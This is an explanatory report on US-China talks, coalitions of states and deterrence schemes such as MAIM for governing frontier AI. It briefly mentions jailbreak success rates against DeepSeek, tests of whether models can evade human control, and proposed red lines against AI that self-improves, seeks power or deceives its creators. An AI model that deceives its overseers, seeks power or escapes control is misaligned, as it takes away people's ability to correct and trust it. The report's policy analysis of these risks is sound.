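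American experts could explain how they test whether a model can design new pathogens or evade human control. Chinese officials could describe four years of registering and testing models under detailed regulations that, in Sheehan's view, did not dramatically slow innovation. Each side has reason to want the other's models to be safe, since a criminal can use a model from anywhere. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) reports, for example, that common methods of getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from one of DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems.

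Sheehan would decide what to share by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. The figures are illustrative, and real cases would be harder to judge because nobody can measure safety as a percentage.

Sheehan wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the technology and its risks, without having to believe the other's promises. If Chinese officials say they take some danger "very seriously", the Americans can't accept that as proof, but a detailed conversation will often show whether the Chinese have thought about it and worked on safeguards. This is mainly evidence of competence, because a government that understands a risk may still decide to take it.

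Sheehan's most valuable item, tests for dangerous capabilities, falls into an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider difficult. The *Foreign Affairs* essay proposes a way round this, in which the countries discuss how to run a test but keep its contents secret. They could compare ways of organising red teams, groups that attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, without revealing which tactics succeed. They could also discuss filters that sit outside a model, but not its inner workings. This would protect secrets but sacrifice some safety, because a test can miss a dangerous ability if the testers don't know how to draw it out. A laboratory that learned only the procedure might wrongly conclude that its model was safe.

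### What unofficial dialogues have produced

Scientists and former officials have kept talking through Track II dialogues, unofficial meetings that don't bind governments. Kimmel cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), among the best known, brought senior scientists together in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. IDAIS has mainly produced joint statements.

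Scientists at the Beijing meeting proposed red lines, including a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. Under the proposals made in Venice, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports, developers would have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross such lines, and countries might make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also urges states to prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification.

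It's impressive that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on this much, and Bucknall and colleagues cite the Venice meeting as a reason to consider joint work on verification. But the red lines are not binding, and the one on self-improvement has not stopped leading companies from trying to automate AI research.

Other meetings have produced reports on terminology and safety research. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, these talks led to three reports on terminology, which address words that mean different things in China and the United States. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the 2025 Singapore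 Consensus on safety research. Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), covers how to assess the risk of losing control of AI and how to build secure facilities for testing it.

Siddiqui, Richardson, McGlynn and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found overlaps that could support a productive dialogue. Still, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argues that nothing can substitute for direct talks between governments, even modest ones.

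Two Chinese authors at Tsinghua want those talks to start small. Xiao would begin with the use of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, and would have each government name emergency contact points that could later develop into a fuller crisis system. Xiao also wants safe places for scientists to meet, perhaps in third countries, so that those who speak frankly have no trouble travelling afterwards. Sun Chenghao advises against rushing into military cooperation. Sun would build on the two countries' 2024 agreement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Xiao and Sun work at the same university centre, so they represent only part of Chinese opinion. Xiao puts some of the blame on Beijing for failing to publish a clear agenda.

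Some American experts would start with similar topics. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. Chemical, biological and nuclear misuse scored well on the two measures combined, as did the danger from non-state actors. The former officials, who had taken part in negotiations with China, were much less hopeful than the other group. They gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and using AI to repair open-source software. The poll was small and Kimmel knew most of the respondents, but the gap between the groups is a reason for caution about enthusiasm from people who have never had to negotiate an agreement.

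### Could a rival exploit the talks?

The worry that joint safety work will strengthen a rival is easiest to answer for research that is already public. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a joint safety institute modelled on one that the United States and the Soviet Union founded in 1972. Spying never became a major problem there because the institute did no secret research. The same policy would protect a joint AI institute but limit what it could offer, since a rival can read published research anyway. The main benefit would be that the researchers get to know and work with one another.

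Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, raises a more serious objection in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He believes Beijing uses safety talks to seek the technology it needs to catch up. At the two governments' first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about US export controls on chips. The *Foreign Affairs* essay gives a similar account of why the meeting failed. Kimmel adds that either government might hold talks for show, or to delay something it dislikes.

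Sheehan replies that the United States should refuse any bargain in which China offers safety measures in return for chips, and should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. Under his approach, stalling would gain them little because the United States would keep developing AI and enforcing its export controls during the talks. McGuire accepts that a narrow dialogue could build relationships for later negotiations, provided Washington tightens export controls at the same time. Xiao, by contrast, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before they meet. If American officials postponed controls to protect a meeting, the talks would give China more time.

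*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, warns that useful talks may drift into binding limits that only one side obeys. It recommends that the United States and China talk without signing any agreement. It also criticises the US decision to put the Treasury secretary in charge of the talks, because finance officials are no better placed than diplomats to discuss how to test a model.

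Goodwill can disappear when a government changes or a crisis occurs. After Geneva the two governments planned further meetings, but none had taken place by September 2026, more than two years later and well into a new American administration. China had earlier suspended military and climate talks over the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. Unofficial dialogues have lasted better, and the people who run them can prepare the way for officials. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing where they tested ideas about loss of control before the 2026 summit. Elmgren and Koh want the hotline to have formal recognition, terms for renewal and lasting investment, so that a new administration would inherit trained staff and working procedures. These measures would protect the hotline from neglect, but a leader could still decide to stop answering it.

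## Proposals for coalitions of states

Supporters of coalitions do not want to depend on a single relationship between two governments, since a hotline, for example, works only while both are willing to answer it. They propose starting with states already willing to accept common rules for AI, then using what those states control, such as chips, models and large markets, to bring in the rest.

One reason to start with a small coalition is that worldwide talks have achieved little. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, considers binding coordination on AI difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions. The United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty because it can regulate at home if it chooses, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. The United Nations works largely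 by consensus, so its texts tend to include only what the least willing government will sign, while a coalition that chooses its own members can ask more of them.

A small group of states could also cover most of the world's frontier computing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Rules that bound only American developers would therefore reach about three quarters of that computing power. But a coalition without China would leave out the rival that American officials worry about most, and if the United States stayed out, the remaining members would have little computing of their own to regulate.

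To grow, a coalition needs something valuable that it can withhold from outsiders. For example, its members might share their best models only with countries that accept their safety rules. A government outside the coalition would then join if access were worth more to it than the freedom it gave up. As more countries join, the coalition's market grows and outsiders lose more by staying out. This works only if outsiders can't easily get the same benefit elsewhere and believe the coalition will provide it once they comply.

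A coalition may try to build trust with rivals or to protect its members against them. If it wants a rival's trust, it has to let the rival join on stated terms, apply the rules to its own leader and show outsiders some evidence that members comply. A protective coalition keeps technology away from the rival and reduces its members' dependence on the rival's supplies. This may be sensible and may increase trust among members, but it gives the rival no reason to trust how they build AI.

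### OpenAI's proposed forum

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump's talks with President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a US-led global body for AI governance that included China. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for nuclear energy and includes China. One way to create the body would be to connect the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other governments were setting up. White House officials had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

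In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and dangers. As an incentive, it would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wanted government representatives and independent experts to take part, and that he thought the forum could restrain laboratories that might otherwise race unsafely because of commercial rivalry.

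Altman's forum could be useful even if China stayed out. A common standard would make it easier for American developers to slow down together, if someone enforced it. But Altman's proposal leaves enforcement unsettled, and a data centre is harder to inspect than an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers rules closer to those of the US aviation regulator, which are more prescriptive than the standards Altman describes. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution argued that the G7 should accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if those standards are enforceable.

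Another weakness is that OpenAI can't guarantee the promised access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly withdrew both models. A country that had rewritten its laws to qualify for American AI would want assurance that the US government couldn't cut it off in the same way. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a forum that rewards good behaviour with products like its own. This is a reason to let someone other than the developers decide who has complied, but not a reason to reject the idea.

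China would be the hardest country to attract because it develops its own frontier models, so it has less to gain from access to American ones than a country with none of its own. The IAEA, which Altman cites as proof that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together, policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union kept enlarging their arsenals. A body with similar powers over AI might supervise most of the world but leave the two leading countries nearly unrestricted.

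### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The US government is pursuing a different kind of coalition through Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the founding text, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). They promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies from undue access or control. The declaration does not limit AI development or create a body to check that members keep their commitments.

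In this text, a "trusted" partner is mainly a supplier that will not cut off minerals, dump subsidised goods on the market or let a hostile state into its networks. The term does not cover whether the partner's laboratories can control the models they build. In the version of the declaration in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories want networks "free from control" by "countries or entities of concern", a phrase missing from the Australian text. The Australian text's softer wording may have made it easier for states that trade heavily with China to sign, but it didn't change the purpose. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the initiative as an attempt to build a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

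By Tanner and colleagues' count, ten new partners joined Pax Silica at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. They included Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives resilient chip supplies and new opportunities for European business as reasons for signing. At the same summit, 35 countries, including the United States, endorsed a statement in favour of policies that promote growth in AI. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, told the meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

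On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some early reports counted nine governments in all because they left out Singapore. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which quotes the State Department at length, members will use a common framework to identify two kinds of asset that need protection:

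- **Sensitive technologies**, including software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage.
- **Critical infrastructure**, including the ports, power networks, communications and digital platforms that AI supply chains depend on.

The signatories also proposed five working groups. One covers the security and resilience of what the State Department calls "super intelligence", but the declaration aims to prevent theft, sabotage and dependence on unfriendly suppliers. It could reduce one danger to everyone by preventing theft, since developers cannot control stolen models, but it would not help a Chinese official judge whether an American laboratory was training something unsafe.

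Even as a protective coalition, Pax Silica remains unfinished. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the founding declaration a non-binding statement of intent that repackages policies already under way. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the November text leaves open how members will carry out their commitments. In March the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much the government had spent.

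The State Department has invited bids for a cargo-checking system that could also help build trust with rivals. The project would start in Panama, with up to $50 million for each award. The system would use cryptography to verify shipments and AI to assess their risk, and qualifying cargo would pass through customs faster. If it could track shipments of chips, it would give inspectors part of the record they would need under a verified limit like the one proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But Chinese officials are unlikely to rely on records that only the United States and its partners can see, so the system would need shared access or independent operators before it could serve both sides.

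### The World AI Cooperation Organization and the United Nations

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founding members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that is meant to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

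The state news agency's summary contains no limit on members' AI, no duty to disclose anything and no inspectors. WAICO's stated aims are broader than those of Pax Silica and include safety, which the American initiative largely leaves aside, but aims alone give an outsider little assurance. Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as part of a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. They also report that China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation at the conference in Shanghai that week, covering computing, open ecosystems and security. The cooperation in that plan may be closer to what many members hope to get.

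Both blocs have understood that most governments want help to develop and use AI. Organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank such help (capacity-building) first, while most other groups put safety first. Chatham House similarly finds that many developing countries put access to infrastructure, data and computing ahead of writing their own rules. A coalition that offers access is therefore likely to attract members, but getting them to accept burdensome safety rules in return is harder.

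All 193 UN member states had a seat at the Global Dialogue, alongside companies, scientists and civil society. This gives it more legitimacy than Pax Silica or WAICO, but it cannot compel anyone to act. The US government took part only at working level. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may do more to build trust. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel, which has 40 members from every UN region. Chatham House argues that states can't conclude agreements on AI while they disagree about the basic risks. An assessment that both American and Chinese officials accepted would at least give them common facts. The panel's preliminary report found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven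 months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on.

Bengio and Ressa chose not to make policy recommendations because they feared this would politicise the panel's evidence. Their caution protects the panel's standing with governments that disagree about policy. It also means the panel can tell states how large a danger is but not whether a particular country is doing anything about it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes many of the international discussions of AI and security in 2025 as exploratory, focusing more on terminology and concerns than on concrete remedies.

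### The network of AI safety institutes

Coalitions need technical staff, not just diplomats, to test AI models. In November 2024, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founding countries, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In joint exercises, members have run the same tests on the same models, sometimes in several languages, to check whether their methods give consistent results.

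This work is modest, but a larger coalition would need it. If British and Japanese teams get different results when testing the same model, neither government can rely on the other's certificate. Lehane's plan would build on these links, with the advantage of using people who already know how to test AI.

The institutes are weak, however, compared with the companies they examine. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its institute in 2023, which Chatham House says is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. Most of the institutes also lack the power to demand access, so they rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. The American institute has evaluation agreements with five leading companies, but Tanner and colleagues note that an executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of a separate scheme for early access to powerful models.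 They find it unclear whether that scheme will use the institute's tests. Foreign governments would have trouble building a coalition around an American institute whose role at home is uncertain.

### A joint laboratory and a coalition of middle powers

Some proposals would change who builds advanced AI. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose an international laboratory that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Member states would ban such development elsewhere on their territory, jointly support the laboratory and share its benefits. Companies could still make narrower systems.

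A joint laboratory would solve part of the trust problem, because American and Chinese scientists working on the same model wouldn't need to infer from satellite images or test results what the other side was building. They would also have no national lead to protect, at least inside the laboratory. But each government would still have to make sure that the other had no secret project, so the scheme needs nearly all the verification that a ban would need. The laboratory would also have to keep the shared weights safe from every member's spies. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis acknowledge that they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or how to enforce it.

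Concentrating the work in one place also concentrates power. If the laboratory succeeded, whoever controlled its board would control the most capable AI. Members would have to agree in advance on who could use it and for what, and they would need confidence that the host country would not seize the laboratory. These questions are at least as hard as the ones about computing limits.

Middle powers, influential countries that can't compete with the United States or China at the frontier of AI, have a different reason to form a coalition. They bear the risks of the AI race but can't stop it alone. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes a binding agreement that these countries could begin without either superpower. Members would agree not to develop superintelligence and would accept verification. They would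 use trade restrictions to press other countries to join, and would keep stronger measures in reserve against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

This plan is attractive because it doesn't have to wait for Washington and Beijing. Middle powers have little of the world's AI computing, but some control things that computing depends on. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines the most advanced chip factories need. Helberg made a similar point about the San Francisco Declaration. He noted that the know-how for a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), which relays his remarks from the *Financial Times*.

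The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have joined the US-led Pax Silica. A middle-power coalition that wanted them to use their position against an American company would have to persuade them to risk their access to American models and possibly their military protection. Chatham House finds that anxiety about access has already made middle powers less willing to adopt strict rules.

### How the designs compare

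| Design | Members and leader | What members receive | What they must accept | Who checks | How outsiders join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's forum (proposed) | Governments, companies and experts; the United States leads | Access to advanced AI, standards and risk analysis | Common safety standards | Unsettled; perhaps linked safety institutes | Take part and follow the rules |
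| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026; the United States leads | Investment, reliable suppliers and possibly faster customs | Non-binding pledges on supply chains and technology security | No common inspectors | Sign the declaration |
| WAICO | 29 founding signatories; China proposed it and hosts it | Cooperation on innovation and governance | General principles | No inspectors in Xinhua's summary | Join the agreement |
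| UN Dialogue and panel | All 193 UN members in the Dialogue; 40 experts on the panel | A hearing and a shared scientific assessment | Nothing binding | The panel assesses evidence, not compliance | Every UN member already takes part |
| Safety institute network | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Shared methods and test results | Technical cooperation | National institutes, mostly with developers' consent | Take part through a national body |
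| Joint laboratory (proposed) | States that sign; they run it together | A share of the laboratory's benefits | A ban on advanced AI development elsewhere | Left open | Sign and accept the ban |
| Middle-power coalition (proposed) | Middle powers, without a superpower at first | Joint bargaining power | A ban on superintelligence | A verification system among members | Accept the ban and inspections |

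The existing groups require very little of their members, and groups that would require real restraint have only been proposed. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to 24 in about six months, which is good evidence that states like to join groups that offer economic benefits, but not that they would accept inspections or stop a training run to remain members.

### Would rival blocs deepen distrust?

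Critics fear that competing coalitions will worsen relations between the United States and China. Ten days after the San Francisco signing, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and of blockading the AI supply chain. A Chinese state newspaper would probably have criticised any such agreement, so the accusation is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing believe. But those officials could reach the same conclusion from the declaration's timing and content. The United States and its partners signed it shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi, and it promises joint action against unauthorised transfers of the technology China wants.

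Distrust could grow even if every step were defensive. Suppose the coalition stops selling China a certain kind of chipmaking machine as a precaution against military use. Chinese planners see an attempt to hold their country back, so they pay for domestic replacements. If the replacements work, a verified limit becomes harder to reach. The coalition can no longer offer the machines as a reward for accepting safety rules, and outsiders would find it harder to track chips from a separate Chinese supply chain than from one that runs through a few well-known factories.

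Supporters reply that a club with valuable benefits gives outsiders a reason to comply, and that waiting for universal agreement means having no rules. Some evidence suggests that the blocs are less rigid than their critics fear. Kazakhstan, for instance, belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Chatham House describes Pax Silica as a "coalition of capabilities" that rests on exchanges of economic benefits rather than common values, and it cites the AI policy scholar Anton Leicht's argument that such a coalition might eventually prove stronger than one based on values. A group based on interests can in principle admit a country whose politics its members dislike.

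The reply is convincing for countries without frontier AI of their own. They have much to gain from access and little ability to race, so a coalition could get them to adopt rules on dangerous models or the resale of chips. This would help because a deal between the United States and China would still leave other countries free to catch up. The reply is much less convincing for China, which can supply many of the same benefits to itself and its friends. Beijing might accept common rules that it helped to write, as Lehane's inclusion of China allows, but it would probably see an invitation to follow American rules under American leadership as an attempt to manage its decline.

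A coalition could avoid some of the damage by keeping safety separate from competition over supplies. Its members might restrict chip sales while still telling China about dangerous incidents, publishing their testing methods and stating what any country would have to do to join the safety rules. The most persuasive step would be to let outsiders see how those rules apply to the coalition's leader, because a rival has little reason to accept limits that the strongest member escapes. The United States has not yet done this. The executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release, and explicitly states that it does not create mandatory licensing.

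## The case for relying on self-interest and deterrence instead

Verified limits, hotlines and coalitions all require a rival to cooperate, whether by giving access to its data centres, answering calls or signing an agreement. Other writers would rather rely on what each state will do anyway to protect itself.

Their advice is easiest to compare from the position of a state that is falling behind. Suppose state A has convincing evidence that state B will probably be able to deploy very powerful AI within two years, and A fears this would threaten its security. Analysts call this the rival AI deployment problem. A can let B go ahead and hope that the system is safe and that B doesn't use it against A. It can negotiate with B over when and how to deploy the system. Or it can try to coerce B with sanctions, cyberattacks or the threat of military strikes.

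Great powers sometimes acquiesce, as the United States did in the 1940s when it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb. But few governments would plan to put themselves at a rival's mercy, so the debate is mostly about the alternatives to acquiescence. Some people think fear of a common danger is enough to make negotiation work. Supporters of deterrence rely on coercion. Others hope to avoid A's position by keeping their own country in the lead, but if they succeed, their rival will be in that position and face the same choices.

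### Shared danger without trust

Shortly before the US-China talks of September 2026, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz argued for negotiation in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026). They write that "mutual trust is not a prerequisite" for serious talks about pacing AI, and that both governments only need to understand how bad it would be to lose control of the most advanced models. In their view, researchers trying to keep AI under control are short of time, not chips, energy or money, and the two countries could give them more of it.

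They think Beijing has its own reasons to want this. The Chinese Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party probably believes it has its own laboratories under control. On this account, it has more to fear from an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, so it should want to know what Washington is doing to prevent that.

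This is an inference about what Chinese leaders think, and the public evidence for it is thin. Xi said at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization that AI must always remain under human control. China's state broadcaster published a post proposing that China and the United States distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress treats the post as a possible opening, although the post also demanded that Washington first prove that its rules bind American companies.

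The think tank proposed five results for the September talks:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A shared definition, narrow at first, of a "genuine security threat" that would require steps to pace frontier AI.
3. A working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations, with a date for its next meeting, to discuss how each side uses testing and restrictions.
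4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling models.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi that they are concerned about loss of control and will discuss pacing.

Self-interest was apparently enough to get the US and Chinese governments to agree on an incident channel, but not on a slowdown in AI development. They also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue with no commitment to slow down, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

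One reason may be that each side fears the other's laboratories more than its own. If Chinese leaders think the danger comes mainly from American companies, they will want those companies to show restraint but have much less reason to slow their own developers. American officials could reason the same way about China. Before giving anything up, each side would want evidence of what the other's laboratories were doing, which brings back the problem of verification.

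The proposal to publish safety research also depends on some trust, because outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory has published its best methods. The Center for American Progress replies that publishing might help even if only the United States did it, since Chinese developers could use the methods to make their own models safer. This is a good argument for publishing methods that only improve safety. But the think tank also claims that better alignment and control techniques give nobody a long-term competitive advantage, whereas Bucknall and colleagues found that some of these techniques make models more capable.

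### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. MAIM is partly a prediction of how great powers will behave and partly advice on making that behaviour less dangerous.

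*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop new weapons quickly enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. No promise would reassure the rival. Russia, for instance, would take little comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful purposes. The rival would also suffer if the leading state lost control of what it had built. It therefore has strong reasons to spy on the leading state's projects and disable any that seem about to succeed. A state that expects this has less reason to begin such a project, and if each country can disable the other's projects, both hold back.

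Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate after an attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state acts before a rival finishes its AI project, and the prospect of sabotage can deter the rival even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

Deterrence requires each state to see what the other is building. The main red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement by a very large number of AI systems working without human researchers. A state would have to tell such a project apart from a data centre that answers customers' questions. It would also need ways to interfere, such as covertly degrading a training run or, in order of escalation, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Escalating gradually would give the other side chances to back down.

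Each state would also have to leave its own projects exposed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can observe their work and cyberattacks remain effective. That would be hard to reconcile with companies' need to stop criminals from stealing their models.

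MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the scheme with seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds difficulties with all of them.

| Condition | Difficulty in the case of AI |
| --- | --- |
| The rival can't reach its goal without crossing the red line | The line is so close to superintelligence that there may be little time left to respond |
| The other side can monitor the line | Developers themselves struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less |
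| The other side can state the line clearly | Progress is gradual and general, so a better programming model is probably also a better AI researcher |
| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| The threatening state is willing to act | Open attacks on data centres could start a wider conflict |
| The cost to the rival exceeds the gain | A delay is a small cost compared with the prospect of world dominance |
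| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Fear, ambition or politics at home might lead its leaders to take extreme risks |

On the last condition, MIRI allows that uncertainty could also make leaders more cautious.

### Seeing enough to deter

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways a state could misjudge a rival. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. If the US then sabotaged the project, it would be making an unprovoked attack. Or the spies might miss a new model design that needed far fewer chips, and the US would do nothing until it was too late. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025 partly because its makers had relied on better algorithms and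 less hardware.

The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that superintelligence might arrive without leaving the kind of trace that the first Soviet nuclear test left. Aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive traces of that explosion, and even then some American officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb.

Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that work spread over many laboratories is hard to track. Spying can also raise tensions, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. A state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information about its progress. If each side suspects the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first.

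Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an unrestrained race would be safer. But MAIM doesn't give either government better intelligence, and mistakes become more dangerous when governments have prepared to act on them.

They have a better reply on red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But AI research is being automated gradually, unlike a power cut, which happens at a definite time. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in little over a year, and it would be hard to pick the day on which a rival should have acted. Hendrycks and Khoja draw their line at fully autonomous research,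 a later stage of the same trend. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years after that, which would leave time to respond. MIRI thinks it might come too quickly for a response.

Inspections would make the line easier to see, and the original proposal suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it can't detect them until it has used the threat to obtain inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening to attack targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or sites unrelated to AI, but that is much closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence and verification developing together, with spying at first and agreed inspections later. They argue that governments won't rush to accept inspections without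 a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would provide one.

Nuclear deterrence needed agreements too. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that might have undermined deterrence. Similarly, under MAIM, a state that kept its data centres vulnerable would have to believe its rival was doing the same.

### Delay and escalation

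Even a state with excellent intelligence might not be able to do enough damage to a rival's AI project. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier version if someone tampers with a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. The essay also mentions war games in which American and Chinese players repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects and slowed them down without stopping them.

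In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the related objection that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well carry on and hope the programme survives. To change this, the rival would have to threaten something besides the programme. That would replace a threat to make the programme fail with a threat to punish the country, which is usually less stable.

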